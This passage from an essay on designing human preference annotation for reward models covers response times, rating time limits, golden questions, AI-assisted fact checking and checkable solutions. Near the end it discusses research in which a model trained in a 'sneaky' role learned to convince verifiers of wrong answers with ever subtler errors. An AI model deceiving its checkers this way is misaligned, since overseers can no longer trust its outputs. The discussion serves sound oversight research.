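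Xing recommends collecting response times to separate close answers from hidden differences, but they can do this only partly. The same 60–40 split could come from a careless rater with her barrier at 1 and a difference of 0.2, who decides in about one second, or from a careful rater with her barrier at 5 and a difference of 0.04, who takes about 25 seconds. We can tell from the times that the first rater barely looked. But a subtle flaw in a bad answer slows down the evidence just as a small difference in quality does, so the careful rater could take 25 seconds in either case. The bar experiment can't settle this because every difference in it was in plain view.

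### Gains with simulated and real times

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of reward models, the error in scores learned from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, but only polynomially when the model also learns from response times. All their experiments used simulated response times. The largest, which used images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset with about 500,000 examples, also used simulated choices.

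*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* has a somewhat firmer basis because its simulations use models fitted to three real datasets of choices and response times. Adding response times helped mainly when preferences were strong and made little difference when they were weak. A difference between answers that is hard to spot looks like a weak preference, so response times probably help least with the comparisons that hurried raters get wrong. According to the paper, response times from crowdworkers may also be unreliable because the workers' focus varies.

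Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times, and only within groups where times should be comparable, such as one rater's verdicts on texts of similar length. It trains the reward model to give larger score differences to comparisons the rater decided faster. With simulated times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model.

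The method failed with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI answers, and tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The ordinary model scored 52.6. Adding response times lowered the score to 47.2, about the same as the 47.7 from adding random numbers instead. A likely reason is that MultiPref's response times include extra work, such as rating each answer's truthfulness and explaining the choice.

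Agreement between raters worked better, raising the score to 55.6. But measuring agreement requires several raters per comparison (MultiPref has four), and the method would fail where raters make the same errors. If all four judge by length, they agree, and the method treats their verdict as a strong preference.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study raters who want different things. Suppose seven in ten raters prefer A by 1 and the other three prefer B by 4, measured in log odds. A wins 52% of the votes, so the reward model scores it higher, although raters prefer B by 0.5 on average. We can't infer this average from anonymous choices alone, but raters who strongly prefer B decide quickly. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if each person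 makes only one choice.

The proof requires every rater to have the same barrier, which is doubtful for a hurried workforce. With a difference of 0.2, a rater whose barrier is 2.5 takes 5.8 seconds on average. Someone who assumed that her barrier was 5, like everyone else's, would infer from that time a difference of about 0.86. The method could therefore treat impatience as strong preference and give the least careful raters the most influence.

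| Study | With response times | Choices only | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Error grows polynomially with reward size | Error grows exponentially | Simulated |
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Finds the best option more often | Finds it less often | Simulated from models of real people |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial data | Same accuracy with 61–83% of the data | Needs all of it | Simulated |
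| Kaufmann and colleagues, AI answers | 47.2 on RewardBench 2 | 52.6 | Real |
| Echenique and colleagues, choices about money | 0.998 match with the average preference | 0.993 to 0.994 | Real |

The last row comes from 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. A perfect match would be 1, and choices alone already came close to that. In the only test on real comparisons of AI answers, using response times made the results worse.

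### When the timer sets the time

All these methods assume that the rater decides when to stop. Take a rater with her barrier at 5 and give her a ten-second limit, ignoring reading time:

| Difference per second | Average time without a limit | Comparisons cut off at ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 seconds | 77% |
| 0.2 | 19 seconds | 69% |
| 1 | 5 seconds | 3% |

Under a timer, a rater's response times still distinguish an obvious difference from a small one, but they barely distinguish a small one from none. The timer also forces her to choose before she has enough evidence, so the formulas that link choices and times to the size of the difference no longer hold. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in part of their analysis, but they apply the cap to the recorded times after the person has finished deciding, so it doesn't change the decision as a timer does.

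Long answers make this worse. If reading two answers takes 4 minutes and 12 seconds of a five-minute limit, a rater who reads everything will submit in the last 48 seconds, whatever she thinks of the answers. Some employers also treat very fast work as a sign of AI use, so a rater who has already decided has a reason to wait before submitting.

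## How can annotation direct attention to what matters?

An organiser who hires raters can usually pay for only a certain number of hours. Within that budget, the organiser decides how long a rater gets for each comparison, what she sees, and what she earns for getting it right.

### Many quick labels or a few slow ones?

Suppose a pair of answers takes t₀ seconds to read, and evidence builds up only after that. By the deadline formula, when a flaw is faint, a rater who spends t seconds beats a coin toss by a margin roughly proportional to √(t − t₀). The information in her label grows with the square of that margin, so it is proportional to t − t₀. With T seconds of rating time, the organiser can buy T/t labels:

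total information ∝ (T/t) × (t − t₀) = T × (1 − t₀/t)

If t₀ is 60 seconds, the last factor is one third for 90-second labels and 0.8 for 300-second labels. The slower labels therefore provide 2.4 times as much information in the same number of hours, even though there are fewer than a third as many of them.

Suppose the signal-to-noise rate d is 0.02. A rater is then right 54% of the time after 90 seconds and 62% of the time after 300 seconds. To get a majority verdict that is right 95% of the time, the organiser needs about 350 quick labels, which take 8.8 hours in total, or 43 slow ones, which take 3.6 hours.

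Xing proves more generally that the total information raters attended to, not the number of labels, limits what a developer can learn.

The conclusion reverses for easy comparisons. Each label in the table is on a different pair, and a rater provides one bit when she settles with certainty a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

| Signal-to-noise rate d | Right after 90 seconds | Right after 300 seconds | Bits per hour, 90-second labels | Bits per hour, 300-second labels |
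|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | 62% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 61% | 78% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 99.9% | 17 | 12 |

In the last row, most of the extra time goes to confirming what the rater already knows.

Quick labels can also be accurate when there is almost nothing to read. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. Workers missed some dogs and reacted late to others, so each worker saw the images in a different random order, and a statistical model matched each keypress to an image. Five workers at this speed were as precise as three careful workers who took 1.7 seconds per image, and they used a tenth of the total time. The method can miss more dogs than careful labeling does. It suits questions that a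 person can answer at a glance, but checking whether a citation is accurate usually takes longer.

Longer time limits also don't help if raters don't use them, as with the lawyers who stopped after two minutes. But the calculation overstates the value of quick labels if hurried raters all rely on the same cue.

Reading time also matters when raters look for the best of many answers. In *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2022) divide a fixed amount of time among options that give noisy evidence immediately, with no reading time. When time is very short relative to the noise, it is best to examine five options equally and ignore the rest. If I change their model so that each answer takes one minute to read, with ten minutes in total, the best number falls from five to three.

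*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some practical evidence for careful labelling. In that project, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and software curated tens of millions more. The verified pairs were only a couple of per cent of the final pool but accounted for most of the reward model's improvement. This shows that verification is valuable, but the project didn't compare time limits, so it doesn't show whether more time per pair would help.

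An organiser can also mix types of label. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between correct answers, which are usually expensive, and pairwise preferences. Their method learns from the data which split minimises the variance of the final estimate.

### Showing raters less

An organiser who wants correct verdicts may do better to withhold some information, like the aligned sender in Bloedel and Segal's model. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management* that full information is always best if and only if there is a single issue, such as whether an answer is right, with the same stakes every time. With several issues, a rater may focus on the wrong one.

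In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) use the example of a teacher and a student to work out what information to hide. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number from −1 to 1, and loses marks equal to the squared distance from the correct answer. The teacher cares only about the marks, while the student also minds the effort of learning, which is κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after the lesson.

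Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.8. If the teacher explains everything, the student learns just enough to rule out either "true" or "false" for each question. He answers 2/3 or −2/3 and never learns which questions are uncertain. His average loss is 0.22.

The teacher can do better by presenting about a fifth of the true and false questions as uncertain. This makes the shortcut less useful, so the student finds it worthwhile to learn everything the teacher presents. He gets the misdescribed questions wrong and all the others right, and his average loss falls to 0.14. As κ rises further, the teacher does better by presenting the uncertain questions as true or as false. Once κ is above 2, the student learns nothing no matter what the teacher does.

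Counting his effort, though, the student was better off with the full explanation.

A rater comparing two answers divides her attention among issues such as accuracy, completeness, tone and layout. If she tends to spend her time on layout, an organiser could show both answers as plain text. The organiser could also direct her towards accuracy by showing her one claim with its source and asking only whether the source supports it. These suggestions extrapolate from Lipnowski and colleagues, who don't study raters and whose model has a teacher who blurs facts rather than separating aspects. They do cite a closer parallel, in which a judge excludes some evidence so that a jury examines the rest more carefully, and in some examples the jury then makes fewer errors.

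Splitting aspects among raters leaves less time for judging, because each rater has to read the answers. If reading takes 60 seconds and the total budget is 300 seconds, three raters who each judge one aspect have 120 seconds left for judging between them, compared with 240 for one rater who judges everything. The three raters would also have 240 seconds if each aspect needed only a short extract that takes 20 seconds to read. But extracts can hide a flaw in how the parts of an answer fit together, such as two accurate claims that together don't support the conclusion.

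Someone also has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone, a judgment that a rater who sees the whole answer makes without instructions. No rater will penalise a flaw in an aspect that the organiser left out. I would use separate questions for flaws the organiser knows raters miss, and keep some whole-answer comparisons to catch the rest.

### Bonuses and planted questions

An organiser who pays raters for correct verdicts has to know some of the correct verdicts in advance. It is common to plant "golden questions", comparisons with known answers, among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that pays a base wage plus a bonus if an annotator's estimated effort passes a test. In one version of the model, effort multiplies the difference in reward between the answers, so it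 plays the same role as the attention multiplier, β.

If effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging an annotator would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions. Four times as many questions would turn a 10% error rate into about 0.01%. But with more questions, a careful annotator becomes nearly certain of her bonus, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. By that formula, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

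Their theory implies that golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary comparisons. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared such questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed any, and the gap was larger with realistic questions than with attention checks. This is good evidence that realistic questions identify careful annotators, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

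To find questions with clear answers, Liu and colleagues propose choosing the comparisons about which an existing reward model is most certain, perhaps with experts filtering the results. On most of the datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of its most certain comparisons. My main worry is that these are likely to be the comparisons people can judge quickly. If the reward model has learned to favour length, some will also be comparisons in which the longer answer won. A bonus based on them would pay raters to keep doing what hurried raters already do, and would give them no more reason to look for subtle flaws.

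A better source would be good answers to which someone has added a known error. The organiser then knows the correct verdict, but the rater has to look for the error. The errors would need to vary, because raters will learn to look for whichever kind the test contains, such as wrong dates.

### Getting more from each reading

Another approach is to collect more feedback from a rater once she has read the answers. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark good and bad passages. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new training pair in which the later version counted as better. One reading can produce about ten pairs this way, instead of one.

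Four people compared answers from the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The model trained on plain choices had an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, of 1465. The model trained on step-by-step rewrites had a rating of 1634, which corresponds to beating the other model about 73% of the time. Because there were so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 4 to 247 points.

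It is unclear how much of this gain comes from attention. Marking added only 36 seconds, which leaves little time for more careful reading, and the rewrites may account for much of the improvement. Raters also can't mark a flaw they haven't noticed, and different raters almost never marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that nobody asked raters to mark everything, so a missing mark isn't a disagreement. That is a fair defence on matters of taste, but it is less reassuring for factual errors, because a missing mark may mean that the rater didn't notice the error.

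Marking passages is still worth the small effort. It lets the organiser see what a rater objected to, which a choice alone doesn't show, so a developer can check whether anyone ever objects to a source.

### Quotes and critiques

If checking takes up raters' time, software can do part of it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out verbatim quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They showed different groups of raters different parts of its output. The raters judged sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and the main results concern the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on only about 60% of these.

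| What raters saw | Raters right when the assistant was right | Raters right when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quotes were the only form of help that raised raters' accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but raters made more mistakes by following them when it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Search results without quotes made no detectable difference, perhaps because raters still had to find the relevant passage themselves.

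The benefit didn't last. By a later round, the same pool of raters had improved with practice, and quotes no longer helped significantly. Showing raters the assistant's full output with its confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help. An organiser therefore has to keep testing an aid after introducing it.

A more basic problem is that quotes can mislead, as the selective ones did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If the model under training supplies the quotes, they become part of its justification, and training rewards whichever quotes win the rater's approval. Jain and colleagues avoid this by having a separate assistant do the searching. If that assistant is never rewarded for the rater's approval, it has no direct incentive to mislead, though it can still pick the wrong passage by mistake.

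Critiques carry a greater risk because they come with a conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The rater's verdict would then add nothing to the AI's. The evidence so far is mixed. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

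A critique should direct the rater's attention and leave the verdict to her. If a critic reports that a program reads past the end of the list on line 12, the rater knows where to look and can reject the claim if the line is fine. An assurance that the program contains no errors saves her no work unless she takes it on trust. So a critic should report suspected flaws and their locations, and not give reassurance.

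AI can also decide which items people look at. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and sent people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where it was unsure. This was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone, and adding quotes raised accuracy to 91.3%. Raters could also spend nearly seven times as long on each of these sentences in the same total hours.

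Errors the AI is confident about may never reach a person. *ACT as Human* (2025) measures this for an AI critic that selects labels for human review. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect critic would need people to review only that 15%. When people reviewed only this minimum number of labels, the real critic missed some errors on all six datasets, and models trained on the labels did slightly worse. A 10% buffer of extra review nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

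I would spend part of any such buffer on items picked at random. If 2% of the labels the critic passed are wrong, checking 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Random checks can also reveal a kind of error that the critic never flags, which checking more of its flagged items cannot do.

### Training models to be checkable

A developer can also change the answers themselves, by training the model to write ones that take less time to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a much smaller model as the verifier. They also trained the model to play a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for convincing the verifier that wrong solutions were right, so that the verifier would learn to catch them. People working under time pressure later judged the solutions from the model's helpful role about as accurately as those from the model before training, although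 the trained model solved more problems.

Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Their checkable model solved about 60% of the school maths problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* largely removes this drawback by using a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's finished solutions. The translator loses reward for changing the solver's answer and for making a wrong answer especially convincing.

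| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The size of the tax avoided is less certain than it looks in the table, because the third model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score. A bigger limitation is that no people judged the rewritten solutions. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but nobody has tested whether raters can check them faster.

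Training a model to convince a checker may teach it to deceive one. In the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, the same model played a helpful role and a sneaky one, under different instructions. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, because the errors became subtler. One reply is that a developer would release only the helpful role, and could use the sneaky one to produce realistic errors for training critics and for raters' golden questions. I find this reply reasonable when the developer knows the right answers, as in school maths, because the helpful role then gets no reward for convincing the checker of a wrong answer. Without known answers, the model is again rewarded for whatever convinces the checker.

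A checkable solution also needs a checker who knows enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026) discusses Zhang and Sedoc's (2025) condition that the verifier must be able to confirm valid answers and spot errors before reaching a fatigue limit. In the paper's experiments, one language model, the verifier, questioned another about its answers. This worked well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, the verifier was only about as accurate as chance at accepting or rejecting answers because it lacked the knowledge to challenge them.

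The same limit applies to people, and it affects how an organiser should spend the budget. When a flaw is faint, the information from an hour of rating is proportional to d² as well as to 1 − t₀/t. A specialist who picks up evidence twice as fast as a general rater therefore provides up to four times as much information per hour. A rater who can't follow the subject has a d of zero, so giving her more time doesn't help.
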